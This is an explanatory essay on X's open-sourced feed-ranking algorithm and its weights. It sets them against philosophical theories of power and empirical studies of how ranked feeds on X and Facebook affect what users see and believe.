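# Whose power is it when a feed-ranking algorithm shapes public attention?

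## How does a ranked feed decide what people see?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user. Amazon began recommending products this way in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000, according to an essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute. On X, TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, the system orders posts and videos into a feed. Billions of people use such feeds, and most never reach the bottom. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds. The order therefore determines much of what people see, and there is evidence that it can change what some of them think.

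It seems natural to call this influence power, but it is harder to say whose power it is. A company runs the system, advertisers pay for it, and users supply the behaviour it learns from. Software does the sorting, with no employee looking at the result.

Early Facebook and Twitter showed people posts from the accounts they had chosen to follow. Resharing then let a post travel far beyond its author's followers. In what Narayanan calls the algorithmic model, the platform picks from all available posts the ones a given user seems most likely to react to, and whom the user follows hardly matters. TikTok's For You page comes close to a pure version of this model, and other platforms have been moving towards it.

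Platforms rank posts by the reactions they are likely to get because reactions are easy to count. These recorded reactions, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time, are called engagement. A company may ultimately want revenue, or contented users who come back for years, but software can't use either goal directly to choose which post to show one person right now. Platforms use engagement as a substitute because they can measure it within seconds. YouTube ranks by expected watch time, and Facebook ranks by a weighted mix of likes, reactions, reshares and comments.

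X offers an unusually detailed public example. X (2026) describes the stages of its For You feed in the README, or explanatory file, for the code it released in May. A release on 13 August added the numbers that set how much each type of reaction counts relative to the others, and made the codebase 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch story excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The latest version dates from early December 2026. Outsiders can read the code and run parts of it, but they cannot confirm that X's servers run exactly the same code.

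### One request, step by step

When someone opens the For You tab, X's servers fetch that person's recent engagement history and the list of accounts they follow, then gather a few thousand candidate posts. A component called Thunder supplies recent posts from followed accounts. Another, Phoenix, searches the rest of X. It turns the user's history and each post into long lists of numbers, all the same length, then multiplies the user's list by each post's list entry by entry and adds up the results. The posts with the highest totals become candidates. Simple filters then drop duplicates and any post that is too old, has already been seen, comes from a blocked account or contains a muted word.

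Phoenix also predicts how a user will respond to each post, using a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, that X adapted from its Grok-1 model. The network takes in the user's history and a candidate post and returns the probability that the user will like the post, reply to it, share it, mute its author, report it and so on. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's walkthrough of the August code, counts about sixty predictions, including how many seconds the user will spend looking at the post. The network learns what makes a post relevant to whom from past behaviour, not from rules written by engineers. In effect, it estimates how people like this user reacted to posts like this one.

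The next step turns all these predictions into one number:

score = Σ (weight × predicted probability)

X scores a post by multiplying the probability of each kind of reaction by a weight and adding the results. A model predicts the probabilities, while X sets the weights as constants in a configuration file. Facebook's 2018 formula, as Narayanan reconstructs it from leaked documents, used the same kind of weighted sum, plus an adjustment for how close the user was to the poster.

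Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026; roughly, "Copying a link is worth 40 times a like") lists the weights in the August release. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* gives one close reader's account for December.

| Predicted reaction | Weight, August 2026 (Antipov) | Weight, December 2026 (Mick) |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Click on the post | 0.4 | 0.274 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 4 |
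| Send by direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Mark "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 | −234 |

In August, a reply had a weight of 5, or 20 for an original post whose author and viewer followed each other. Mick also gives a weight of 20 for December in the mutual-follow case and mentions no change for ordinary replies.

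The weights multiply the chance that this particular viewer will react, not the number of reactions a post has already had. After the August release, people divided 234 by 0.5 and announced that one report cancels 468 likes, and a day later X's developers added a comment to the code to correct them. A report is on average more than a thousand times less probable than a like, so without a very large weight it would hardly affect the score.

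Several rules then change the result. If one author has many posts in the running, the second keeps 62.5% of its score, the third 43.75%, and so on, down to 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75% of their score. A new post from a small account can be moved up to around fifteenth or sixteenth place, which gives it a first audience. Another step spreads out similar posts. The top 50 then go through a separate visibility check for problems such as spam and violence, and the user sees 35. The check skips 26 of its tests when the user follows the author, so a post can appear in a follower's feed but in no one else's.

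X inserts ads after ranking the posts. The default ad code separates posts that X classes as safe for brands from the rest, and places ads only next to compatible posts. This can move ordinary posts out of the positions the ranking gave them. The public code leaves out the auction that picks the ads, the trained numbers inside Phoenix and the way X builds each user's action history, according to *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the August release.

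Then the person scrolls, and X logs what they do. X uses the log as fresh history for the next request, although a refresh within three minutes may reuse stored scores. The log is also used to retrain the model. Training compares the model's predictions with what users did and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error. Feeds can collect a lot of this data. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, and skips half the videos, leaves a record of over half a million videos.

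### A toy case with two posts

Suppose a feed has room for one more post and considers only likes and replies. Post A is a news report. The model gives this user a 0.10 chance of liking it and a 0.01 chance of replying. Post B is an angry post, with a 0.05 chance of a like and 0.03 of a reply. (The numbers are invented, and generous: on most platforms users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts.)

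| | Post A, news report | Post B, angry post |
|---|---|---|
| Like weight 1, reply weight 1 | 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 | 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08 |
| Like weight 1, reply weight 10 | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35 |

With equal weights, the news report ranks first. With the reply weight at 10, the angry post ranks first by a wide margin, even though the user, the posts and the model have not changed. X used the same ten-to-one ratio for ordinary replies in August.

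The company chooses the weights. Anyone who sets the reply weight above 2.5 ranks B above A, whether or not they have thought about angry posts. Companies do adjust these weights. X raised its penalty for "not interested" four times between August and December, the first two times by exactly 10%, which suggests that someone was adjusting it by hand. Under X's August weights, B would score 0.175 and A 0.10, but reports carry a negative weight, and a predicted chance of about 1 in 3,000 that the user will report B would be enough to erase its lead.

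The probabilities are based on users' behaviour. If people like this user replied to angry posts half as often, B's reply probability would fall to 0.015 and the two posts would tie at 0.20. One person replying less often would have a smaller effect, because the prediction draws on many people's records. A reply also doesn't show that the person wanted to see the post. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study in which researchers surveyed 715 X users about their values and then compared each person's For You feed with the feed of accounts they followed. Posts at odds with a user's values were more likely to be amplified into For You than posts in line with them. The researchers attribute this to people often engaging with what they disagree with, which the platform treats as interest.

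Creators supply the posts, and they learn what scores well. Some write posts just to attract replies, and X now labels these as bait. According to X, a labelled post gets no credit for predicted replies, which would cut B's score from 0.35 to 0.05. Mick thinks the rule is probably in effect but cannot confirm it, because the last switch is not in the public code.

Advertisers make it profitable for a company to hold people's attention, although neither of the two sums includes them.

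The 0.03 comes from the model fitted in training; nobody at the company wrote it down. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), a comment from a German media research institute, argues that Elon Musk, X's owner, doesn't need his programmers to write his worldview into the code, because the model only has to have learned that anger keeps people on the platform. The comment dates from January, before X had published its weights, and it interprets the design without measuring what the model does. The toy case also suggests that the comment overlooks the effect of the weights, since with equal weights the news report stays on top even though the model has learned the same link between anger and replies.

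### What "unaware" means

The ranker consists of the learned model and the scoring rule. The optimizer is the ranker plus the training process that adjusts it to increase a set quantity, called the objective, such as predicted replies or watch time. At X, training makes the predictions more accurate, and sorting by the weighted score uses those predictions to produce more of the reactions that X has chosen to reward.

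X's ranker appears to be an unaware optimizer, meaning one that has no representation of itself, of people as having beliefs that can be changed, or of influence as useful. Calling it an optimizer does not imply that it has a purpose of its own. It takes a record of past engagement and a set of candidate posts, and estimates how one person will react to each post. None of the published outputs estimates what the person will believe afterwards. Post B's score of 0.35 does not record that the post is angry or that reading it might harden somebody's opinion.

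Narayanan says that recommendation algorithms in general look for patterns in behavioural data and lack common sense. His example is ads that show earwax or toenail fungus, which he attributes to low click rates rather than malice. Ads get so few clicks that the system counts one as a success if even 0.1% of people click out of morbid curiosity, and it does not count the people who recoil and leave the page.

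This description is based on the ranker's inputs, its outputs and what its training rewards, and nobody has published an examination of the live model's internals. A network that predicts replies well may contain some internal pattern that tracks anger, but that would be far less than representing people as having beliefs that one can change. The description also covers only the ranker and its training, not every program in the pipeline. X uses Grok, a language model, to read posts and attach the bait labels. A system that can recognise an attempt to provoke replies plausibly does represent something about influence, but Grok passes only a label to the ranking.

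The optimizer is unaware, but it still puts post B at the top of the feed. There are four possible answers to whose power this is.

- The power is the optimizer's, because its fitted model and scoring rule are what put one post above another for each user.
- The power is the company's, because it deploys the optimizer, chooses the weights and can change them.
- The power is the advertisers', because their money pays for the feed and makes attention worth capturing.
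- The power is nobody's in particular, because users and the algorithm produce the result together and no single party directs it.

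## What does it take to have power?

The four answers differ partly over facts, such as how much the weights matter, and partly over what something must be like to have power. A river can flood a town, but we wouldn't compare its power with the mayor's. Some theorists would say this is because the river has no intentions. Others think intention is unnecessary, and require instead that the holder of power could have acted differently or tends to get what it would like. A few think power can exist without a holder.

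### Power to and power over

"Power to" is the ability to bring about outcomes. Someone who can drive has the power to get to the next town, whether or not they go. This kind of power requires little of its holder and need not involve anyone else. In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) gives the political example that wealthy voters may have more power to influence elections than poor ones.

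One party has power over another if it can shape the other's prospects, options, beliefs or desires. In Lazar's example, Alice wants Bob to hand over his employer's secrets. If she breaks his arm, she directly makes his life worse. If she threatens to have it broken, she takes away his option of staying silent unharmed. She can also show him evidence that disclosure would benefit society, which changes what he believes and perhaps what he wants. A feed affects its readers mostly in this last way, although it can also change the prospects of a creator who needs an audience.

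Power over others can be harmless or even welcome. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides how a team trains and who plays where. The players have agreed to this, and the coach uses the position to improve their skills and careers, so it would be odd to say that the coach disempowers them.

According to Lazar, how much power a party has depends on how large its effects are, how much of a person's life they touch and how many people it can reach. Small effects can add up. Someone who could shift each voter in an evenly divided country by a fraction of a percent would have a great deal of power over the electorate, despite having almost none over any one voter.

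### Getting one's way on purpose

Max Weber, one of the founders of sociology, defined power as the probability that someone will carry out their own will despite the resistance of others. The philosopher Bertrand Russell defined it as the production of intended effects. A landlord who raises the rent over the tenants' protests has power under both definitions. A gardener who plants a hedge to keep out the wind has power only under Russell's definition, because nobody resists.

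Both definitions require the holder of power to have a will or an intention. This requirement fits ordinary judgement in many cases. A guest who accidentally knocks over a vase has affected the host, but we would not say the guest has power over the host. The requirement also makes power easy to trace, since an intended effect leads back to somebody's decision.

Defining power as the ability to produce intended effects leaves out a lot. Investors who move their money can put people they have never heard of out of work, and officials who follow a procedure can cause harm they did not foresee. The sociologists Lukes and Haglund (2005) argue in *Power and Luck* that ignorance of an effect shows only that it was unintended, and that it may still have been within someone's power. If they are right, a company can have power over what its feed does to people even when it did not expect the results.

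### Changing what someone does

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl says that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He gives the example of a man on a street corner who commands all drivers to keep to the right. They all do, but most people would think him mad if he claimed power over them, because they were going to keep right anyway. A policeman does have power over drivers if he orders them to turn at a junction where most traffic goes straight on, and they turn.

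He then turns this into a subtraction:

M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the probability that B responds in a certain way if A does something, and p₂ is the probability of the same response if A does not. Suppose a student has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If his professor asks politely and the chance stays at 1 in 100, M is zero, and asking gives the professor no power in this matter. If the professor threatens to fail him and the chance rises to 99 in 100, M is 0.98.

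Dahl's formula does not include what A wants. He imagines that whenever he tells his son to stay home and mow the lawn, the boy goes swimming, though he would otherwise have stayed home. Dahl calls this negative power and accepts that it sounds odd. One could apply the same subtraction to a feed by taking the chance that a user replies to an angry post when the feed puts it first and subtracting the chance when the feed leaves it out. Performative power, a measure of how much a firm can change a population's behaviour by changing its algorithm, uses a similar comparison.

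Dahl adds two conditions. There must be some connection between A and B, and A must act before B responds. One of his examples shows why the order matters. A corporation's president appears to run the company because the top officials carry out every policy the president announces, but the head of the sales department suggested each of those policies to the president first.

He also limits power to relations among people, including groups, offices and governments. Everyday speech extends the word to animals and objects, but he excludes them for the practical reason that human beings alone give a researcher enough to study. He therefore leaves out machines without arguing that they could not have power.

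The measure also does not produce a single ranking of the powerful. Dahl can almost always get ten students to take an examination on a Friday afternoon, while the New Haven police can stop about half the students who park near his office from overstaying. He thinks the question of who has more power has no answer, because the kind of response, the number of people and the change in probability cannot be validly combined on one scale. The same difficulty arises in comparing a company and an advertiser that affect different things about the same feed.

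### Keeping matters off the agenda

In the 1960s the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected to studies, including Dahl's study of New Haven, that looked for power only in open decisions. Suppose a head teacher writes the agenda for staff meetings and never lists pay. The teachers complain about pay among themselves, but at meetings they vote on other things, such as parking. Anyone who studies only the votes will conclude that the head seldom gets involved, and will miss the head's power to keep pay from being discussed.

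On Bachrach and Baratz's account, a person or group has power to the extent that it creates or reinforces barriers to the public airing of conflicts, whether it does so "consciously or unconsciously". Someone setting an agenda, for example, may keep a conflict off it simply by reusing last year's. People who benefit from the status quo can keep challengers out by supporting the usual procedures, even if they don't know that they have challengers.

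The account still requires that the holder have values or interests that the barrier protects, and that somebody have a grievance, even if they mention it only to friends. Where nobody has a grievance, Bachrach and Baratz think an observer has to presume that people agree. These requirements matter for feeds. A feed has room for only a few of the candidate posts, so an unseen post alone does not show that someone has kept a matter off the agenda.

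Bachrach and Baratz also distinguish several ways of securing compliance, such as coercion, which works by threats, and authority, which works because people find the command reasonable. In manipulation, people comply without recognising where the demand comes from or exactly what it is. Manipulation is the closest fit for a feed, because people often cannot tell why a post has reached them, but it fits only if somebody is making a demand.

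### Shaping what people want

Lukes, in *Power* (second edition, 2005), questions whether power requires a grievance. A can have power over B by getting B to act against B's wishes, but A can also shape those wishes, so that no conflict ever comes into the open. Lukes calls shaping people's wishes the supreme exercise of power and thinks it mostly happens in ordinary ways, through schooling, upbringing and the mass media. Lukes and Haglund cite the campaign to repeal the US estate tax, whose backers often presented repeal as a help to small farmers, although the very rich stood to gain by far the most.

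Lukes thinks people can do this without knowing it. He criticises Bachrach and Baratz for treating every exclusion as a kind of decision, when groups and institutions can keep a bias going through habits that nobody chose. An organisation can have a policy that no single member decided on, and its form can favour some people over others without anyone having planned it.

Lukes and Haglund go further and drop the requirement that the powerful do anything. Failing to act can be an exercise of power, as when the United States declined to ratify the Kyoto protocol on climate change. But a failure counts only if the agent could feasibly have acted and it makes sense to hold them responsible for not doing so. The powerful also need not have wanted the particular result, though on the whole results should serve their interests or at least not damage them, since someone who always loses is hardly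 powerful. On this view, someone can therefore exercise power without knowing it, but only if they have interests and could have acted otherwise.

The political scientist Nelson Polsby had already attacked the idea that analysts can identify people's "real" interests. He argued that if researchers may set aside what people say and do whenever it conflicts with the theory, no evidence could disprove the theory. Lukes replies that a claim about interests must rest on hypotheses that evidence can support or refute. That is reasonable, but anyone who applies his account to a feed will find this requirement hard to meet. A user who enjoys angry posts may have learned to enjoy them from the feed or may have enjoyed them already, and nobody can tell which without evidence of what the user would have wanted without the feed.

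### An ability and its vehicle

The political theorist Peter Morriss holds that power is an ability, so having it depends on what the holder could do if it chose. A judge who has never jailed anyone still has the power to do so, and we can know this before the judge sentences anyone. Morriss distinguishes ability from what he calls ableness, which is what someone can do in their actual circumstances. A strong swimmer in a desert has the ability to swim but not the ableness.

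Pamela Pansardi, another theorist, stressed that people's abilities depend heavily on other people, which makes "power to" and "power over" hard to separate. Morriss, in *A response to Pamela Pansardi* (2012), accepts this dependence as a fact about society but denies that it changes the concept of power. He would also define "power over" more narrowly.

Morriss's best-known warning is against the fallacy of confusing a power with its vehicle. In the philosopher Anthony Kenny's example, whisky has the power to intoxicate, and the alcohol in it is the vehicle of that power, the ingredient that enables whisky to intoxicate. People commit the fallacy when they count an army's tanks and call the total its power, because an army with a thousand tanks and no fuel can't do much with them.

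The rational-choice theorist Keith Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, replies that counting resources is not a mistake if one counts them relative to what others have. What someone can do with a fortune depends on how rich everyone else is. This reply justifies careful measurement, but not calling a resource power regardless of context. Bales uses "power" in a sense common in writing on AI takeover, to mean roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of goal. His example is money, which Morriss would class as a vehicle. Dahl made a similar distinction when he called the base of a president's power, such as patronage or the veto, inert until somebody exploits it.

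The distinction suggests that a feed's ranker is a vehicle, and that the power belongs to whoever can use the ranker. But the vehicle of one thing's power can also have a power of its own. Alcohol is the vehicle of whisky's power to intoxicate, yet it can intoxicate people without whisky. The ranker might likewise have its own power, though whether that would be the right sort of power is a further question.

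### Power and luck

People can also get what they want because others happen to want it too. The political philosopher Brian Barry used "luck" for the probability of getting what you want without trying, and "decisiveness" for how much trying increases that probability. Suppose a café owner wants the council to close her street to cars, and the chance that it will is 0.7 if she does nothing and 0.8 if she lobbies. Her luck is 0.7 and her decisiveness is 0.1. She will probably get what she wants, but we can infer little from that about her power, which for Barry depends on how much opposition she could overcome if the councillors were against her. Similarly, Mexico's interests tend to coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, which makes Mexico luckier but not more powerful.

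Dowding built this into a broader theory, which Lukes and Haglund describe in order to criticize it. Dowding measures an agent's power by how likely it would be to get its way by acting, across every situation that differs from the actual one only in what everyone else wants. When people's position in society brings them what they want without any effort, he calls this systematic luck. His main example is capitalists, who benefit whether or not they lobby because governments seeking re-election avoid harming business. Capitalists have power as well as luck only if they could respond when someone challenged them. Dowding also warns against assuming that when some people are powerless, others must be stopping them.

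His warning matters for feeds because an advertiser may benefit from a ranking system that it could not alter. Lukes and Haglund accept that benefiting does not prove power, and that anyone who alleges power has to show it. But they object that "luck" is a poor name for an advantage that returns year after year. A comparison with Scandinavia shows that governments' political choices gave capitalists more power in some countries than in others, and calling the result luck hides those choices. Dowding (2021), in *Individually lucky, collectively powerful*, still treats systematic luck as part of the explanation of powerlessness and defends power as a simple notion.

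### The robbed almsgiver and the mafia godfather

Abizadeh (2025) gives the most detailed reply to Barry and Dowding in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*. He first distinguishes several things called "power". Entity power is a thing's mere capacity to cause changes, which a river or a drug also has. Agent power is an intentional agent's capacity to obtain what it might want. Structure power is the effect that social structures themselves have on people, distinct from the power of anyone within them.

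Under Abizadeh's welcome test, someone who helps to cause an outcome exercises power only if he favours that outcome. Suppose a man takes out his wallet to give alms, and a thief sees it and robs him. The man helped to cause the robbery, but he did not exercise power over the thief. If he were an undercover police officer trying to catch a known mugger, the same movement with the same result would be an exercise of power, because he would favour the outcome. Before the event, the test is whether the outcome would come about if the agent favoured it. John Stuart Mill deplored the power that Victorian law gave him over his wife, but he had it, because he would have got his way if he had wanted to.

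When an agent obtains something by acting, two more tests apply. The intentional action test requires that the outcome come about through the agent's intentional actions. The linkage test requires that the agent's favouring the outcome help to explain the intention behind those actions. Intending the outcome is sufficient to pass the linkage test, but not necessary. Abizadeh describes business "disrupters" who want only to muck around and see what happens. They favour the whole package of results, including their own role in producing it, so they exercise power even over results they did not aim at. An agent can also regret one part of the package if it favours the rest strongly enough.

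The agent's contribution does not have to be decisive. Suppose three assassins push a car over a cliff, when any two of them could have done it but none could have done it alone. Each still played a part. The agent does not always have to be a cause either. Suppose a farmer needs rain and plans to switch on her rainmaking machine if the sky stays clear. It rains, so she leaves the machine off. According to Abizadeh, she ensured that it would rain without causing it.

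Abizadeh disagrees with Barry and Dowding mainly about people who don't act at all. A mafia godfather's men know his aims so well that they carry out his wishes before he voices them. When a police officer starts to build a case against him, they kill the officer without telling the godfather. Abizadeh calls this elicitory power, which is agent power that works without the agent acting, because others anticipate and serve the agent's wishes. It requires only the welcome test, in both versions. The men may be loyal because they fear revenge, but they don't have to be. In one variant the godfather is old, bedridden and unable to punish anybody, and his men serve him because they can't imagine doing anything else.

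Power differs from luck in that the results would change if the agent's wishes changed. If a neighbour happens to splash water on your dry garden, you are merely lucky, unless the neighbour would have stopped had you wanted the plants left alone. A reliable water supply benefits you every day, but it would keep delivering water even if you came to prefer a different drink. Capitalists have more than luck, because if their profits came to depend on well-educated workers, they would want higher taxes to pay for schools, and a government anxious to keep the capitalists would raise taxes.

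Dowding's test for power keeps the agent's wishes fixed and varies everyone else's, whereas Abizadeh's varies the agent's wishes. The old godfather fails Dowding's test, because he could do nothing if his men lost interest in him, but passes Abizadeh's, because for now they do whatever he wants. Dowding's test is probably more useful to a rival who plans to take over the gang. Abizadeh's is more useful to a shopkeeper who wants the gang to leave him alone, because it shows whose mind he has to change.

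Abizadeh's reply is less convincing for one of his other cases, a small business owner who cannot move abroad but enjoys low taxes because hundreds of other owners could. Taxes would change if all the owners wanted something different, but not if he alone did, so "luck" seems a fair word for his position.

### Power without a holder

The French philosopher Michel Foucault thought it was often a mistake to look for a person, class or institution that has the power, as all the theorists so far do. He used the example of a prison designed by Jeremy Bentham, where inmates can never tell whether a guard is watching them, so they behave as if one always is. They mostly police themselves, even if the watchtower is empty. Foucault thought that norms of sanity, health and sexuality work in a similar way. People watch and correct themselves and each other, and so become the kind of people the norms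 call for. On this view, individuals both exercise power and are subject to it.

The political scientist Clarissa Hayward makes a related case in *De-Facing Power* (2000), treating power as a network of boundaries, such as laws, norms and social identities, that limit and enable what everyone can do. In a school, both teachers and pupils act within limits that none of them set. This explains why one can often replace every person in an institution and get much the same results, which is hard to explain on the other accounts.

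Václav Havel's example of a greengrocer, which Lukes and Haglund discuss, shows both the appeal of this view and a danger in it. The greengrocer, in communist Czechoslovakia, puts a sign reading "Workers of the World, Unite!" among his onions and carrots. Nobody reads it, but thousands of such signs together remind everyone what the state expects of them, so each shopkeeper who gives in also adds to the pressure on the rest. But the regime can also punish him for taking the sign down, and anyone who looks only at the network of shopkeepers will miss that.

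Abizadeh doesn't deny that structures have effects of their own, which he calls structure power, but he sets them aside because he is interested in agents. Lazar also allows that the word "power" can properly cover both structures and agents. He reserves it for agents because other terms can describe how a social structure distributes prospects and opportunities, but no other term describes the hold that one agent has over another. Structures still matter to him because they often determine who has that hold. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar 2024) applies this usage to software. To say that an algorithm exercises power over people normally means that it enables those who design or deploy it to do so. Lazar has a separate test for AI systems that exercise power themselves.

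This argument is about which word is more useful, so it cannot show that every effect of a feed can be attributed to somebody. Morriss lists three purposes for the concept of power: working out how to get things done, assigning responsibility and judging social arrangements. Lazar's usage suits someone who wants to know whom to persuade or blame, because they need to identify an agent. Hayward's may be more useful for judging a whole system of feeds, creators and habits.

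### What each account requires

The table compares what the accounts require of a power holder. "Able to do otherwise" means the holder could have acted differently or refrained from acting. Where a theorist does not address a requirement directly, the entry gives what the theorist's definition implies.

| Account | Must it cause effects? | Must it be able to do otherwise? | Must it favour the outcome? | Must it intend the outcome? |
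|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weber: carrying out one's will despite resistance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Russell: producing intended effects | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dahl: getting B to do what B otherwise would not | It must change the chance of a response | Yes | No | No |
| Bachrach and Baratz: keeping conflicts off the agenda | Yes | Yes | Only in that the barrier protects its values or interests | No |
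| Lukes: shaping what people want | Yes, if only by failing to act | Yes | No, but the power should not harm its interests overall | No |
| Morriss: power to, as an ability | It must be able to bring them about | Yes | Not to have the ability | Not to have the ability |
| Barry and Dowding: getting one's way against opposition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Abizadeh: agent power through action | No, making sure of the outcome is enough | Yes | Yes, at least as part of a package | No, but it must act intentionally |
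| Abizadeh: elicitory power | No | No | Yes, and the outcome must vary with its wishes | No |
| Abizadeh: entity power | Yes | No | No | No |
| Foucault and Hayward: power without a holder | Norms and structures have the effects | No | No | No |
| Lazar: power over, between agents | Yes | Yes | No | No |

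## How much can a ranking system change what people see and believe?

On most of these accounts, nobody has power over a feed's users unless the feed affects what those users see, think or do. Researchers have measured that effect by switching ranking on or off for volunteers, rearranging people's feeds and recording what a platform recommends to fake accounts. Ranking greatly changes what people see, but its effect on what they believe is smaller, and some experiments have detected none.

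### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a way to put a number on a platform's ability to steer people. A firm's performative power is the largest average change in users' behaviour that it can cause by an algorithmic change open to it:

P = sup over f in F of (1/N) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here F is the set of changes the firm could make. For each user u, z(u) is what they do now, such as how many minutes of political video they watch, and z_f(u) is what they would do if the firm made change f. "Dist" is the distance between the two, and E averages it over chance variation. The effect of a change is the average of these distances across all N users, and "sup" gives the largest effect of any change in F.

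Suppose a platform has three users and only two changes open to it. (The numbers are invented.)

| Minutes of political video a day | Now | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Ben | 20 | 20 | 14 |
| Cal | 30 | 34 | 30 |
| Average distance from now | | 2 | 4 |

The platform's performative power is 4 minutes, because B changes people's viewing more than A does. Under B the three still watch 60 minutes in total, so a researcher who compared only group averages would see no effect, even though two of the three changed their habits. A researcher who tried only A would learn that the platform's power is at least 2 minutes. Any single experiment gives only a lower bound, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in *Performative Prediction*, because the firm may be able to make a stronger change that nobody has tested.

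Like Dahl's subtraction, the measure leaves out what the powerful party wants, so an investigator can estimate it without knowing the firm's objective. But the investigator must choose whose behaviour to look at, which changes to consider and how to define distance. Hardt and colleagues also keep power separate from harm, so a platform would score highly even if the change it could bring about were harmless, such as getting everyone to watch more chess lessons.

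"Performative Power" illustrates its measure with search advertising. Two marketing researchers, Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam, had estimated that moving an ad from the second slot to the top one adds 0.0048 clicks per showing, a 21% increase over the second slot's average of about 0.023. The search engine's performative power is therefore at least 0.0048, provided that the ads one person sees don't affect what another person clicks.

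Hardt and colleagues also built a simple market model to see when a firm has more of this power. People in the model change their behaviour to suit the firm's algorithm as long as they gain more than they lose by doing so. Suppose a place in the feed is worth $100 a month to a video maker, and her best alternative, perhaps another site, is worth $70. She will do at most $30 worth of extra work a month to rank well, which limits how much the platform can change her behaviour. The limit would be $100 if she had no alternative, and zero if the alternative were just as good.

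In the model, a monopoly has the most performative power, and a firm has less when people have outside options. If two firms offer perfect substitutes, people go to whichever demands less of them, and each firm's power falls to zero. Personalisation increases a firm's power because a standard tailored to each person can push everyone to their limit, while a single standard moves only the people who fall a little short of it.

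That last result holds only if people lose nothing by switching platforms. A creator who quits X loses her followers there, so competition probably weakens real platforms much less than the model implies.

Performative power also affects a firm's incentives. Without it, a firm can only fit its predictions to people as they are, but with enough of it, the firm can also gain by steering people towards behaviour that is easier to predict or to sell ads against.

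### Switching X's algorithm on

In 2023, X users could choose between the algorithmic For You tab and a Following tab, which listed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues used this choice to run an experiment without X's help, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). They recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov, assigned each at random to one of the two tabs and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. At the end, 4,965 people completed a survey.

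About three quarters of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, and the rest the chronological one, so the study could test the effects of starting and stopping the algorithm separately. The table gives the change in percentage points relative to people who stayed on their old feed, with 95% confidence intervals for those who started using the algorithm.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on (1,206 people in the comparison) | Algorithm switched off (3,759 people in the comparison) |
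|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9, not significant |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0, not significant |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8, not significant |
| Follows a conservative account (smaller sample) | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2, not significant |

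The intervals are wide, so the true shift in priorities could be anywhere from under one point to nearly nine. But the shifts all go in the same direction, and when the researchers combined every question about policy and current events into one index, the effect of switching the algorithm on was clearer (p = 0.004). They detected no change in which party people identified with, or in affective polarization, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other. The shifts seem to come mostly from Republicans and independents, though the sample is too small to be sure.

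Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Compared with the chronological feed, For You contained 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists. It also contained about 20% more conservative posts and about 3% more liberal posts.

People who started using For You also began to follow more conservative activists. By the end, even in their chronological feeds, which X fills only from accounts they follow, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than in the chronological feeds of people who had never switched.

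Gauthier and colleagues think this helps explain why switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Someone who has used For You for years has already followed accounts it recommended, and posts from those accounts still appear in the chronological feed. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the experiment did not switch the algorithm on and then off for the same people. The two groups had originally chosen different feeds, and people who deliberately choose a chronological feed may react differently to an algorithmic one. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control.

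### Why Meta's experiment found no change in attitudes

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar, earlier experiment run with Meta's cooperation. During the 2020 US election, the researchers moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithm to a chronological (newest-first) feed for three months. According to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, people on the algorithmic feed spent 73% more time on the platforms than the average US user, while people on the chronological feed spent 37% more. On Facebook, the chronological feed increased political content by about 15% and content from untrustworthy sources by about 69%, and reduced uncivil posts by 43%.

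Yet political attitudes did not change significantly. In a companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users and found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including how people rated the candidates.

These results are compatible with those from X. Meta's experiment tested only what happens when people stop using an algorithm, and stopping had no detectable effect on attitudes on X either. Facebook users, too, kept the friends and pages they had added over the years. If Gauthier and colleagues are right, the algorithm could have influenced those users long before 2020 without this showing up in the experiment's results. Nobody has tested this by switching Facebook's algorithm on for people who had been using a feed without it.

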